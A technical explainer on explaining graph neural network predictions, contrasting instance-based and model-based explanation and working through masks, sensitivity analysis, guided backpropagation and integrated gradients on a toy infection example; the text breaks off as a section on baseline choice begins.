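# Instance-based and model-based explanation of graph neural networks, and the four families of instance-based methods

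## What a graph neural network computes and what there is to explain

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and links between pairs of them, called edges. The nodes and edges can be, for example, atoms and chemical bonds, bank accounts and payments, or papers and citations. Graph neural networks are typically used to predict the properties of drug molecules, detect fraud in transaction records and infer the function of proteins. Like most deep networks, they return a prediction without a reason that a person could follow. An explainer is a method that tries to supply that reason, and the target model is the trained network it tries to explain.

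When Baldassarre and Azizpour wrote *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), they knew of no earlier study devoted to explaining graph neural networks. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) presented a general explainer of the same name that year, and others soon followed. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) then divided the field into methods that explain the model as a whole and methods that explain one prediction at a time, and sorted the second kind into four families. Understanding what either kind has to work with requires knowing what the network computes.

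### Message passing and readout

The network takes a graph as two matrices. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, containing that node's features, such as the chemical element of an atom or the age of an account. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and $A_{ij} = 0$ otherwise.

The network works in layers. In each layer every node replaces its current vector with a new one, computed from its own vector and the vectors of its neighbours. This step is message passing. In the notation of Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, slightly simplified, it is

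$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is simply the row of features with which $v$ started.

AGGREGATE merges the neighbours' vectors into one. Because neighbours vary in number and have no particular order, the function has to accept any number of vectors and give the same result in any order. Sums, means and maxima all meet these requirements. COMBINE usually multiplies the result by a matrix of trained weights and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Architectures differ largely in how they define these two functions. A graph convolutional network (GCN) takes a weighted sum in which each neighbour's weight depends on how many edges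 the node and that neighbour each have. A graph attention network computes the weights from the two nodes' vectors with a small additional network.

The step after the last layer depends on the task. In node classification, the model predicts a label for each node, such as whether an account is fraudulent, by applying the same classifier to each node's final vector. In graph classification, the model predicts one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule dissolves in water. A readout function first combines all the final node vectors into one, again by a sum, mean or maximum, and the classifier predicts the label from that vector.

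After one layer, a node's vector reflects its neighbours, after two layers it also reflects their neighbours, and after $L$ layers it reflects everything within $L$ steps. The part of the input graph that can influence a node's prediction is called that node's computation graph. Ying and colleagues based their explainer on the observation that the computation graph and its features fully determine the prediction, so an explanation only needs to consider them. GCNs are a slight exception because they weight each message by the number of edges at both the sending and receiving nodes, and some edges of nodes at the boundary of the computation graph lead outside it. In graph classification, the readout uses every node, so the computation graph is the entire input.

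*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey et al., 2025) defines the computation graph more strictly, with a separate copy of a node for each layer in which its vector still affects the output at $v$. The last layer holds only $v$, the one before it holds the nodes within one step of $v$, and so on back to the input features. An edge runs from the copy of $i$ in one layer to the copy of $j$ in the next whenever the original graph has an edge from $i$ to $j$. This layered graph has no loops, since every edge points forward, and a single edge of the original graph can appear in it several times. An explainer may therefore score an edge once, or once for every layer in which it carries a message.

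The number of routes through the layered graph also grows quickly with the number of layers. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a four-layer network on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, in which each possible edge existed with probability 0.004. A typical node in these graphs receives about four edges, so roughly $4^4 = 256$ four-step routes end at it, and each carries some information into the prediction.

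### Why graphs are harder to explain than images

Many explainers for graphs were first developed for images, where they usually produce a heat map over the picture. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that an image is also a graph, a regular grid with all its information on the nodes. A heat map of pixels implicitly covers the connections too, because every pixel has the same ones. In a general graph, the connections differ from node to node and are part of the evidence. If the edges have no features, a method that distributes credit over input features cannot assign any to an edge, even when the prediction depends on that edge being there.

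Edges are also discrete, either present or absent. A pixel can be brightened by one per cent to see how the output changes, and a whole image can be adjusted gradually from noise until the network is certain that it shows a dog. Yuan and colleagues note that this kind of step-by-step optimisation does not carry over to adjacency matrices, because their entries are discrete. Ying and colleagues raised a related concern about gradients, the rates at which the output changes as an input changes. The gradient for an entry of the adjacency matrix can be very large but only over a very small interval, in which case it is a poor guide to the effect of the whole edge.

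In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) regard the irregular neighbourhoods as the main difficulty. The top left pixel of a photograph has a counterpart in every other photograph of the same size, but the third neighbour of node 17 in one graph has no counterpart in another. One also cannot crop or rescale two graphs to make their nodes line up.

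A graph's structure also carries meaning. In some datasets the nodes have no features and the label depends only on how the edges connect them, so a reader would learn nothing from a separate score for each node. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that matters only when another path exists to close a ring, so the contributions of the edge and the path cannot be measured separately and added up. Small changes to a graph can also be drastic. Removing one atom can leave a different molecule or an impossible one, whereas a picture with one pixel greyed out still shows the same thing. This is a problem for every method that tests a model by altering its input.

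Another difficulty is that people recognise a dog in a highlighted patch of an image at once, but few can do anything similar with a drawing of a graph. Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, asked 22 people with a background in computer science to find the length of the shortest path between two highlighted nodes in 42 drawings of 25 to 175 nodes. With six edges per node, participants failed in more than half of the trials on graphs of 50 or more nodes; with two edges per node, they failed that often on graphs of more than 100. Measures of mental effort rose with difficulty and then fell, probably because people had given up. The study used one type of generated graph, and tracing a path is a narrower task than judging an explanation. However, following a chain of links is about the least a reader must do to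 understand an explanation in the form of a subgraph.

Real computation graphs easily exceed those sizes. *GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) observes that in large networks even the nodes within two steps of a given node can number in the hundreds or thousands. In the paper's survey of 60 people, participants preferred explanations in words, which the paper's own method produces, to drawings of subgraphs. Even specialists in chemistry and biology often do not know which structures ought to matter, so they cannot easily tell a good explanation from one that is merely plausible.

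### Explaining afterwards or building a readable model

One can train a network as usual and explain its predictions afterwards without changing its parameters, which is called post-hoc explanation, or build a model whose workings a person can follow from the start. Yuan and colleagues reserve the word "interpretable" for the second kind of model, such as a decision tree, where the chain of yes-or-no questions that led to the answer is itself the reason. They call a model "explainable" if it remains a black box but may be explained afterwards. Many authors use the two words interchangeably.

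The difference affects how far one can trust an explanation. A post-hoc explanation is a claim about the target model made from outside it, and it can be false. Some interpretable models avoid this problem. An additive model, for example, computes its output as a sum with one term per input, and *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) notes that its importance scores are the literal terms of that sum, not estimates. The usual objection is that models with built-in explanations are less accurate, which *ARM-Explainer* (2025) describes as a trade-off between explainability and accuracy. This seems too strong as a general law, because restricting a model to sums loses no accuracy where the relation to be learned really is a sum. It may lose a great deal where the relation involves rings or other joint effects of the kind just described.

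Attention weights are part of the trained model and look like importance scores, so they can be read as an explanation of its predictions. Ying and colleagues object that an edge has the same attention weight for every node's prediction, although it may be essential to one prediction and irrelevant to another. *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation* (2025) cites recommendations to verify that changes in attention go together with changes in performance before treating attention as an explanation.

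All four families in the survey by Yuan and colleagues explain a prediction after the model has made it, so they exclude models that produce an explanation as part of making the prediction.

### Masks

Many explainers output a mask, a set of weights that specify how much of each part of the input to keep. A node mask has one weight per node, which scales that node's features. An edge mask has one weight per edge, which multiplies the corresponding entries of the adjacency matrix. A feature mask has one weight per feature. In the form that Ying and colleagues use, the same feature weights apply to every node, so the mask can remove "age" from the whole graph but not from a single account.

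A mask is hard if every weight is 0 or 1. A hard mask on edges picks out a subgraph, which is easy to describe and contains only parts of the original graph. The best subgraph is difficult to find, because a computation graph with 20 edges has more than a million subsets of edges, and gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, needs weights it can adjust gradually. A soft mask allows any weight between 0 and 1, so one can train it like any other set of parameters and then discard the edges with low weights.

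Soft masks have a drawback that Yuan and colleagues call "introduced evidence". The target model may never have processed an edge with weight 0.4, so its output for the masked graph may be an effect of that weight. Some methods therefore compromise by sampling weights that are close to 0 or 1 but still permit training.

Masking by zero has another weakness, with both hard and soft masks. If a feature matters to the model but its value for a given node is near zero, multiplying it by zero changes almost nothing, so the feature looks unimportant. To avoid this, Ying and colleagues replace masked features with values drawn from the data.

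### The infection example

Baldassarre and Azizpour tested explainers on a toy problem called Infection. Each node is a person who is either healthy or sick. A sick person infects every neighbour they have a suitable edge to, unless that neighbour is immune. The network has to predict each person's state one step later. A much smaller version, with no immunity and only one kind of edge, can be worked out by hand.

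A healthy node $t$ has three neighbours. Two of them, $a$ and $b$, are infected and have the feature 1. The third, $c$, is healthy and has the feature 0. The target model has a single layer. It adds up the features of the neighbours to get $s$, and outputs a risk score for $t$:

$$s = x_a + x_b + x_c, \qquad y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$$

If no neighbour is infected, $s = 0$ and $y = 1 - 1 = 0$. If one is infected, $s = 1$ and $y = 1 - 0 = 1$. If two or three are infected, $1 - s$ is negative, ReLU turns it into zero, and $y$ stays at 1. So the score is 1 if at least one neighbour is infected and 0 if none is. In this example, $s = 2$ and $y = 1$.

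This is node classification in which AGGREGATE is a sum and COMBINE ignores the node's own vector. The computation graph of $t$ consists of the three edges that lead into it. The example also shows introduced evidence, since a soft mask of 0.4 on all three edges gives $s = 0.8$ and $y = 0.8$, a score that no combination of healthy and infected neighbours could produce.

The formula predates its use on graphs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ to test explanation methods for general neural networks. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network with two inputs, both set to 1, whose output levels off in the same way. Both functions stop rising before they reach the input being explained, and explanation methods begin to disagree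 where the function is flat.

On a graph, the levelling off means that $t$ has been exposed twice when once would have been enough. Such cases make it hard to score explainers against a known right answer, because there may be several right answers. If the test's answer is $a$, an explainer that names $b$ is marked wrong. *GNNInterpreter* (2022), following earlier work on evaluation, calls this the redundant evidence pitfall. In their own version of Infection, He and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on nodes connected to an infected node by a single shortest path.

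The redundancy between $a$ and $b$ remains here, so which of the three neighbours explain the score depends on what we want to know, even though the model's whole computation is known and fits on one line. If we want to divide the score among the neighbours, we might give $a$ and $b$ half each. If we want a smallest sufficient cause, we would name either $a$ or $b$, with no ground for preferring one to the other. If we want to know how $t$ could have stayed safe, we would have to name both.

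## Explaining one prediction versus explaining the whole model

In the infection example, a doctor treating person $t$ would probably ask why the model gives $t$ a risk score of 1. An instance-based explanation answers that question. A health authority choosing a model for a whole city would want to know when the model gives anyone a score of 1, and for that it needs a model-based explanation.

### Inputs and outputs

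An instance-based explainer takes the target model $f$ and one input $G$, and returns an explanation of the prediction $f(G)$. In node classification, it also takes the node whose prediction it explains. For example, Ying and colleagues' explainer returns a small part of that node's computation graph and a small set of features. Other explainers return an importance score for each node or edge. The explanation applies only to that one prediction and doesn't establish how the model would treat another input.

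A model-based explainer takes $f$, usually with a class $c$ and often with a dataset, and returns a statement about how $f$ behaves in general. Shin, Kim and Shin (2022), in *PAGE*, write their explainer $E$ as a function of the class and the target model:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{proto}}^{(c)} = E(c; f)$$

The result is a set of prototype graphs, patterns for which the model is most likely to predict $c$. This definition takes no particular graph as an argument. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (2023) instead starts from a set of graphs that the model labels $c$. It defines a model-based explanation as a distinctive subgraph that is common in this set and that the model also labels $c$ when given it alone.

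*MotifExplainer* (2022) describes model-based methods as independent of the input and as working "without input data". That would exclude PAGE, which finds its prototypes by searching the training graphs. It seems better to take "independent of the input" to mean that the explanation is not about any single input, even if the method uses a dataset to produce it. The two kinds of explanation can then be told apart by changing the input while keeping the target model and the dataset fixed. An instance-based explanation has to change because it now concerns a different prediction, while a model-based explanation has no particular input to replace.

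### Origin and names

Research on graph neural networks took this distinction from work on image and text models. In *XGNN*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020) sorted existing image and text techniques into "example-level" and "model-level" methods. The example-level methods used gradients, visualised the network's intermediate layers, or covered up parts of the input to see how the output changed. The most popular model-level method was input optimisation, which gradually adjusts an image until the network predicts a class with high confidence. Yuan and colleagues knew of only two studies on explaining graph neural networks, GNNExplainer and the work of Baldassarre and Azizpour, and both explained single predictions. XGNN was their attempt at a model-level method for graphs, and it generates graphs that maximise the score for a class.

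The survey that followed in December 2020 has the same first and last authors as the XGNN paper. It kept that paper's term "model-level" but replaced "example-level" with "instance-level". Its overview table lists 16 instance-level methods and only one model-level method, XGNN.

Longa and colleagues call the two kinds of explanation "instance-based" and "model-based", while Armgaan and colleagues call them "local" and "global". Ying and colleagues had earlier distinguished single-instance explanations from multi-instance ones, which cover a set of predictions, such as those for all nodes of one class. This does not quite match the later division, since the set could also be five arbitrarily chosen nodes. "Model-agnostic" describes an explainer that works with many kinds of network, whether it explains single predictions or the whole model. GNNExplainer, for example, is model-agnostic and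 mainly explains single predictions.

### Distinctions that resemble this one

In the survey, Yuan and colleagues describe instance-based methods as giving explanations "for each input graph". This description suits molecules but not node classification, where there is often only one graph and the instance is a node in it. Brain research shows how the description can mislead. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, a review of work on dementia by Tewari, Le and colleagues (2025), describes graphs whose nodes are regions of one patient's brain, and also graphs whose nodes are patients, with edges between similar patients. Explaining a patient's diagnosis means explaining a prediction about the whole graph in the first case and about one node in the second. Both explanations are instance-based, even though the graph of patients contains the entire study population. Model-based explanation is also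 possible for both graph and node classification. XGNN had been demonstrated only on graph classification, but Armgaan and colleagues later produced model-based explanations for node classification.

The access an explainer needs is also separate from whether it explains one prediction or the whole model. A black-box explainer uses only the target model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box explainer also uses its parameters or hidden vectors. Instance-based and model-based methods can each be black-box or white-box. Among model-based methods, XGNN needs only black-box access, while PAGE uses the vectors that the target model computes for nodes and graphs. Among instance-based methods, GraphLime needs only black-box access because it fits a simple model to the predictions around a node, while layer-wise relevance propagation needs the network's weights because it passes the output score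 backwards through them. Yuan and colleagues give access its own column in their table, and Tewari and colleagues likewise classify explanations separately by scope and by dependence on a particular kind of model.

It is harder to separate explaining a model from explaining the data on which it was trained. In *GIN-Graph*, Yue, Qu and Gan (2025) point out that the two explanations may look alike if the model has learned the patterns in the data perfectly, but that an explanation of the model has to use feedback from the model. Suppose that every high-risk person in an infection dataset had exactly two infected neighbours. A search for patterns in the data would find pairs of infected neighbours, although one is enough for the model to predict high risk. The definition in *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* does not entirely prevent this mistake. If we treat each person's neighbourhood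 as a small graph, the pair is common among the graphs that the model labels high-risk, and the model gives the pair alone a score of 1, so the pair qualifies as a model-based explanation. A single infected neighbour also qualifies, and only the word "distinctive" in the definition could separate the two. A better check is to keep the data and replace the model with one that has learned a different rule. If the explanation would stay the same, it describes the data.

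Finally, Yue and colleagues use "local" and "global" in a sense of their own. Both words refer to model-based explanations, and the difference is size. They define granularity as

$$k = 1 - \min\left(1, \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

where $a$ is the average number of nodes in the dataset's graphs and $b$ is the number of nodes in the explanation. If molecules have 20 atoms on average, a nitro group, which is one nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms, has $k = 1 - 3/20 = 0.85$. That makes it a local explanation in their sense. A generated graph about as large as a whole molecule has $k$ near 0 and is global. Armgaan and colleagues would call both of them global.

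### Borderline cases

PGExplainer trains one neural network on many inputs and then uses it to score the edges of any input, including new ones. Its developers, Luo, Zhao and colleagues, argue in *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* that it naturally provides global explanations, because all the explained instances share that network's parameters. Yuan and colleagues classify it as instance-based in their survey but credit it with giving a global understanding of the target model. *LLMExplainer* (2024) classifies it as model-based. The paper also classifies the work of Baldassarre and Azizpour as model-based, which is harder to defend because their methods score one input at a time and learn nothing across inputs.

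PGExplainer is instance-based because its explanation changes with the input. It gives weights for the three edges into $t$ when a user asks about $t$, but for other edges when the user asks about another node. The shared network may well have captured something general about the target model, but a person cannot read it off the parameters because the shared network is a neural network too. Sharing the network does let PGExplainer explain a new input without training again. Shin and colleagues similarly do not count ReFine and CGE as model-based, because these methods find patterns common to a class but can express them only on a specific input. They require a model-based explanation to be a structure that stands on its own.

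An average of many instance-based explanations is a model-based explanation. If someone computes importance scores for a thousand predictions and reports each feature's mean score, the result describes the model in general, not its prediction for any one input. The type of an explanation therefore depends on what it describes, and a method can build a model-based explanation from instance-based ones. Ying and colleagues do this when they combine the explanations for a set of nodes into one prototype. A model-based explanation built this way is not necessarily a good one.

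An explanation of one class is model-based as well, because a class is one of the model's possible outputs and not an input. It is only a partial account of the model, however, and some such accounts are much weaker than others. In the XGNN paper, Yuan and colleagues look for the graph that maximises the predicted probability of a class:

$$G^* = \underset{G}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ P(f(G) = c)$$

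In the infection example, every neighbourhood with at least one infected person reaches the highest possible score, so a search of this kind could return three infected neighbours as easily as one. The result shows one way to get a high score but not which parts were necessary. Armgaan and colleagues aim for a rule that is true of exactly the training nodes that the model assigns to the class. For the infection example, the rule would be "at least one neighbour is infected", which also implies that the score is 0 when no neighbour is infected.

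A model-based explanation is easy to mistake for an instance-based one when its prototypes are real inputs. Yue and colleagues allow the graph that explains a class to be either an existing graph from the dataset or a generated one. Armgaan and colleagues use real nodes, called exemplars, as prototypes. Each exemplar represents a group of training nodes that have the same predicted class and whose final vectors in the model are close to its own. A rule then describes what the group has in common. If a fraudulent account serves as an exemplar, the explanation is still model-based, because it describes the whole group of accounts and would still hold if a similar account replaced the exemplar. An instance-based explanation of the same account would address why the model flagged that account in particular.

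### Whether explanations of single predictions add up

It is natural to think that if we explain enough single predictions, we will end up with an explanation of the model. In the XGNN paper, Yuan and colleagues illustrate the idea with four graphs that a model assigns to the same class. A person comparing them can see that all four contain a triangle of one red, one yellow and one blue node, and concludes that the triangle is what the model looks for. With instance-based explanations the comparison should be easier still, because the irrelevant parts have already gone. The argument has three premises:

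1. Each explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly gives the reasons for its prediction.
2. The sample of predictions covers the model's behaviour.
3. Combining the explanations preserves the conditions under which each one holds.

If all three are true, the combined explanation should be a correct account of the model.

Averaging explanations over a large sample cancels out errors in different directions, but not errors that go the same way every time. For example, a person with three healthy neighbours has $s = 0$ and $y = 0$. The neighbours' features are already zero, so an explainer that masks by zero will give all three a score of 0. It will do the same for every such person, so the average will also be 0. Yet the low risk score depends on all three neighbours being healthy, because a single infected one would have raised it to 1. Longa and colleagues accounted for this when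 they defined the correct explanations for an Infection dataset they adapted from earlier work. For a node that no infected node can reach within two steps, the correct explanation includes every path of up to two steps into that node, because ruling out an infection requires checking all of them. An explainer that draws replacement features from the data would avoid this mistake, but researchers can correct a shared bias only if they know about it.

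Coverage is difficult because the possible inputs far outnumber the available ones. Suppose that everyone in the sample has at most three neighbours, and compare the original model with

$$y' = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - s) - \text{ReLU}(s - 3)$$

The two models agree when $s$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3. With four infected neighbours, the original still gives 1, while the new one gives $1 - 0 - 1 = 0$ and classifies the person as safe. An explainer that removes or masks neighbours never raises $s$, so it would return the same explanations for both models on the whole sample. Trained networks can behave just as unexpectedly. Yue and colleagues show that a model trained on molecules gives one class a probability of nearly 100 per cent for a graph with far more edges than nodes, which no sample of real molecules would have revealed.

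One could reply that only the behaviour on ordinary inputs matters, and for that a random sample goes a long way. Armgaan and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for estimating the share of a class that a given node represents. To be within $\theta$ of the true share with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough to sample

$$z \geq \frac{(2 + \theta)\ln(2/\delta)}{\theta^2}$$

nodes. With $\theta$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05 this comes to about 3,025, however large the training set is. However, if the model treats one input in 10,000 in some peculiar way, a random sample of that size would miss every such case about 74 per cent of the time. That is a serious gap if the purpose is to find rare failures.

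The premise about conditions fails even when every explanation is faithful and the sample is perfect. Suppose three people have three neighbours each. The first has one infected neighbour, the second has two and the third has three. Suppose also that an explainer divides each person's risk score equally among their infected neighbours. The table compares the original model with another, $y = s/2$, in which each infected neighbour adds a half to the score.

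| Infected neighbours | Original model: risk score | Original model: score per infected neighbour | $y = s/2$: risk score | $y = s/2$: score per infected neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average over the six infected neighbours | | 0.5 | | 0.5 |

The averages correctly show that infected neighbours matter, but not that one is enough. A reader cannot use them to distinguish a model in which a second infected neighbour makes no difference from a model in which it doubles the risk score. Healthy neighbours get 0 in both models.

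The individual rows here still contain the information that the averages lose, but in other cases the rows lack it too. The output of the model $y = \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$ is above 0 only when at least two neighbours are infected. For $t$ it gives $\text{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$, and dividing this equally assigns half each to $a$ and $b$, as for the original model. If every high-risk person in a dataset had two infected neighbours, these scores would always be the same for both models.

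Some ways of combining explanations do better. If the explainer returns the smallest sufficient causes instead of scores, the answer for $t$ is "$a$ alone or $b$ alone". Joining such answers with "or" across many people leads towards the correct rule, and Armgaan and colleagues build their rule for a class by joining the rules of its exemplars in the same way. But $a$ and $b$ are particular people who do not appear in other neighbourhoods, so someone has to replace "$a$" with a general description such as "an infected neighbour". If $a$ also has few contacts, "a neighbour with few contacts" would fit too, and the single explanations do not determine which description to use. Testing the general rule on new inputs can show whether the choice was right, but then the tests support the rule more than the explanations do.

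Luo and colleagues also doubt that separate explanations are enough for a global understanding. They describe the way Ying and colleagues combine explanations as an ad hoc analysis added afterwards, and warn that the patterns it finds may not generalise well. Their own solution, a network shared by all instances, makes the explanations more consistent with one another, but it still gives the user a set of edge weights for each input, so the problem of stating the conditions remains.

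### Human checking and unreal patterns

In their survey, Yuan and colleagues say that model-based explanations need less human supervision, since experts have to look at instance-based explanations for many different inputs before they can trust a model. But they say instance-based explanations are easier to understand because they come from real inputs, whereas a model-based explanation may show a pattern that does not exist in the real world. The XGNN paper had already described model-based explanations as more general but less precise. XGNN was the only model-based method for graphs that Yuan and colleagues knew of, so their comparisons rest on one example.

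The claim about supervision is plausible if it means that people have less to read. A model with two classes might need a handful of prototype graphs, compared with one explanation for each of several hundred molecules. In the infection example, one short sentence replaces any number of scores. But some of the work shifts from reading explanations to setting up the method. Shin and colleagues object that someone who knows the field has to design XGNN's rewards by hand for each type of dataset, and that its results are often unreliable otherwise. PAGE does not need such rewards, although its formulation assumes that the number of correct explanations per class is known in advance. Yue and colleagues similarly object that *GNNInterpreter*'s settings take many manual experiments to get right.

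A wrong explanation of the whole model is also more serious than a wrong explanation of one prediction, because it misleads the user about all cases instead of one. Checking a model explanation properly means testing it on many inputs, which brings back much of the work it was supposed to save.

Unrealistic patterns are a concern mainly for methods that generate graphs. The prototypes that PAGE finds come from the training graphs, and exemplar nodes are also real data. Whether an impossible pattern in a generated graph is a defect depends on the purpose of the explanation. A graph that breaks the rules of chemistry does not help a chemist learn which groups make a molecule toxic, but it may be the most useful result for an engineer looking for faults, because it shows that the model is highly confident about an input it should reject.

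Many instance-based methods also use unreal graphs, because they test the model on altered molecules, some of which could not exist. The user sees only the part of the real input that the method selects, which makes the result easier to recognise, at least when it is small. The survey recommends combining both types of method, and the infection example shows how that could work. The rule "at least one neighbour is infected" accounts for every score the model can give, but someone who wants to protect $t$ still has to find out that the infected neighbours are $a$ and $b$.

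## Gradient methods

A gradient method scores each part of an input by how fast the output changes when that part changes slightly. It computes the scores with backpropagation, which is also used in training to find how the error depends on each weight. One backward pass through the layers gives all the scores, so the simplest of these methods take very little compute. Gradient methods need white-box access to the target model, which must be differentiable. Some of them use the hidden vectors of a late layer instead of the input, so Yuan and colleagues call the family "gradients/features-based".

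Most gradient methods for explaining graph networks come from image recognition. Baldassarre and Azizpour adapted two of them, sensitivity analysis and guided backpropagation. In *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Pope, Kolouri and colleagues adapted saliency maps, class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM, and tested them on molecules and on scene graphs, whose nodes are the objects in a photograph and whose edges are the relations between them. Sundararajan and colleagues had already applied integrated gradients to graphs in 2017, when they demonstrated the method on five models, including a molecular graph network.

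### Sensitivity analysis and guided backpropagation

Sensitivity analysis takes the squared derivative of the output $f$ with respect to each input $x_i$:

$$S_i = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Some versions use the absolute value. The method can score any numerical input of a node or an edge, and adding up the scores of a node's features gives a score for the node. The architecture only needs to be differentiable.

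Squaring removes the sign, which can be informative. In Baldassarre and Azizpour's Infection task, the derivative for a node's "immune" feature was negative, meaning that the node would have been more likely to fall ill with less immunity. They therefore showed the raw derivatives in their detailed results. Pope and colleagues instead set negative derivatives to zero and take the length of what remains, which gives one score per node $n$ for class $c$:

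$$L^c_{\text{Gradient}}[n] = \left\|\text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial X_n}\right)\right\|$$

Here $X_n$ is the node's row of features and $y^c$ is the class score before the network converts it to a probability.

Guided backpropagation removes negative values during the backward pass, not just at the end. Suppose a ReLU received the number $z$ when the network made its prediction, and the signal $g$ arrives at it on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes $g$ on if $z$ was positive. Guided backpropagation passes it on only if $g$ is positive too:

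$$g_{\text{passed on}} = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } g > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Guided backpropagation highlights features that raise the output but hides those that lower it. When Baldassarre and Azizpour used it to explain why an immune node stayed healthy, it highlighted a sick neighbour rather than the node's immunity.

The infection example shows a less obvious problem. Its output is $y = 1 - h$, with $h = \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$. A rise in $s$ lowers $h$, and a fall in $h$ raises $y$, so the full derivative is the product of two negative numbers. Guided backpropagation discards the signal at $h$ because it is negative there, and gives every neighbour 0 whatever the input. But the same function can also be written as

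$$y = s - \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$$

In this version, the signal reaches the neighbours through the first $s$, and guided backpropagation discards the negative signal that would have cancelled it. The scores for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 1, even though $c$ is healthy. Sundararajan and colleagues require an explainer to give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, a property they call implementation invariance. Ordinary gradients have this property, but guided backpropagation does not, as this example shows.

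### Saturation

Sensitivity analysis also gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ the same score, 0. Since $s = 2$, the output has saturated, or levelled off, at 1, so a slight change in any neighbour does not affect it. The infected neighbours are the reason for the high output, but their derivatives are the same as the healthy neighbour's.

Trained networks often saturate. If a classifier uses a sigmoid to turn a score into a probability $p$, the derivative of $p$ with respect to the score is $p(1 - p)$. This is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 when $p = 0.999$, so all the derivatives shrink when the model is most confident. Using the score instead of $p$, as Pope and colleagues do, avoids this problem but not saturation in the hidden layers. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes that saliency maps and guided backpropagation both compute variants of the gradient and can mislead when the local gradient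 is zero.

The zeros are still correct derivatives, because making $a$ slightly less infected would not change the risk score. Derivatives measure sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed, while contribution is how much of the present output is due to the input. For a person with three healthy neighbours, $s = 0$ and each derivative is 1. Unlike masking by zero, this correctly shows that an infection would matter. But those neighbours contribute nothing to a risk score of 0. If we read sensitivity as contribution, we would conclude that healthy neighbours matter most when there is no risk, and that infected ones do not matter when the risk is high.

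Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value brings the result closer to a contribution. In a purely linear model it gives the exact contribution, since each term of the output is a coefficient times an input. It cannot help with $t$, because the derivative is 0 and so the product is too. Even with only one infected neighbour, the computed derivative can still be 0, because the function has a corner at $s = 1$, where the slope changes from 1 to 0, and software usually takes ReLU's derivative at such a point to be 0.

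### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by collecting derivatives along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input $x$. The score for input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

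In the infection example, we can take the baseline to be three healthy neighbours, $x' = (0, 0, 0)$, and the input is $x = (1, 1, 0)$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, the features are $(\alpha, \alpha, 0)$, so $s = 2\alpha$. The output rises with slope 1 while $s$ is below 1, which is until $\alpha = 1/2$, and is flat from then on. Therefore

$$\text{IG}_a = (1 - 0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^1 0\, d\alpha\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

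The same calculation gives $b$ a score of one half. For $c$ the integral is also one half, but the factor in front is $0 - 0$, so its score is 0. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the score into the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. This shows that $c$ scores 0 only because its value equals the baseline. The model is as sensitive to $c$ as to $a$ at every point of the path.

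The three scores add up to 1, which is the output for $t$ minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always add up to this difference for networks built from the usual components, and call the property completeness. Completeness also holds for other paths. If we first raised $x_a$ from 0 to 1 and only then $x_b$, $a$ would get the whole 1 and $b$ nothing. They choose the straight line for its symmetry, proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have the same values.

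Software replaces the integral with a sum of derivatives at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the difference in output, and they advise checking that it is. In the infection example, if we count the corner as flat, 20 points give $a$ and $b$ 0.45 each, a total of 0.9, and 100 points give a total of 0.98.

Integrated gradients scores individual features of nodes and, if edges have features, of edges. Like sensitivity analysis, it works with any differentiable architecture. In the molecular network, Sundararajan and colleagues found that several atoms of one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. They traced this to a flaw in the network's design. The network did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features, so atoms of the same type with the same number of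 each kind of bond contributed identically.

### The choice of baseline

Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline, so their sum depends on which baseline is used. The table gives the integrated gradients for $t$ and for another person with three healthy neighbours, using four baselines, each of which gives all neighbours the same value.

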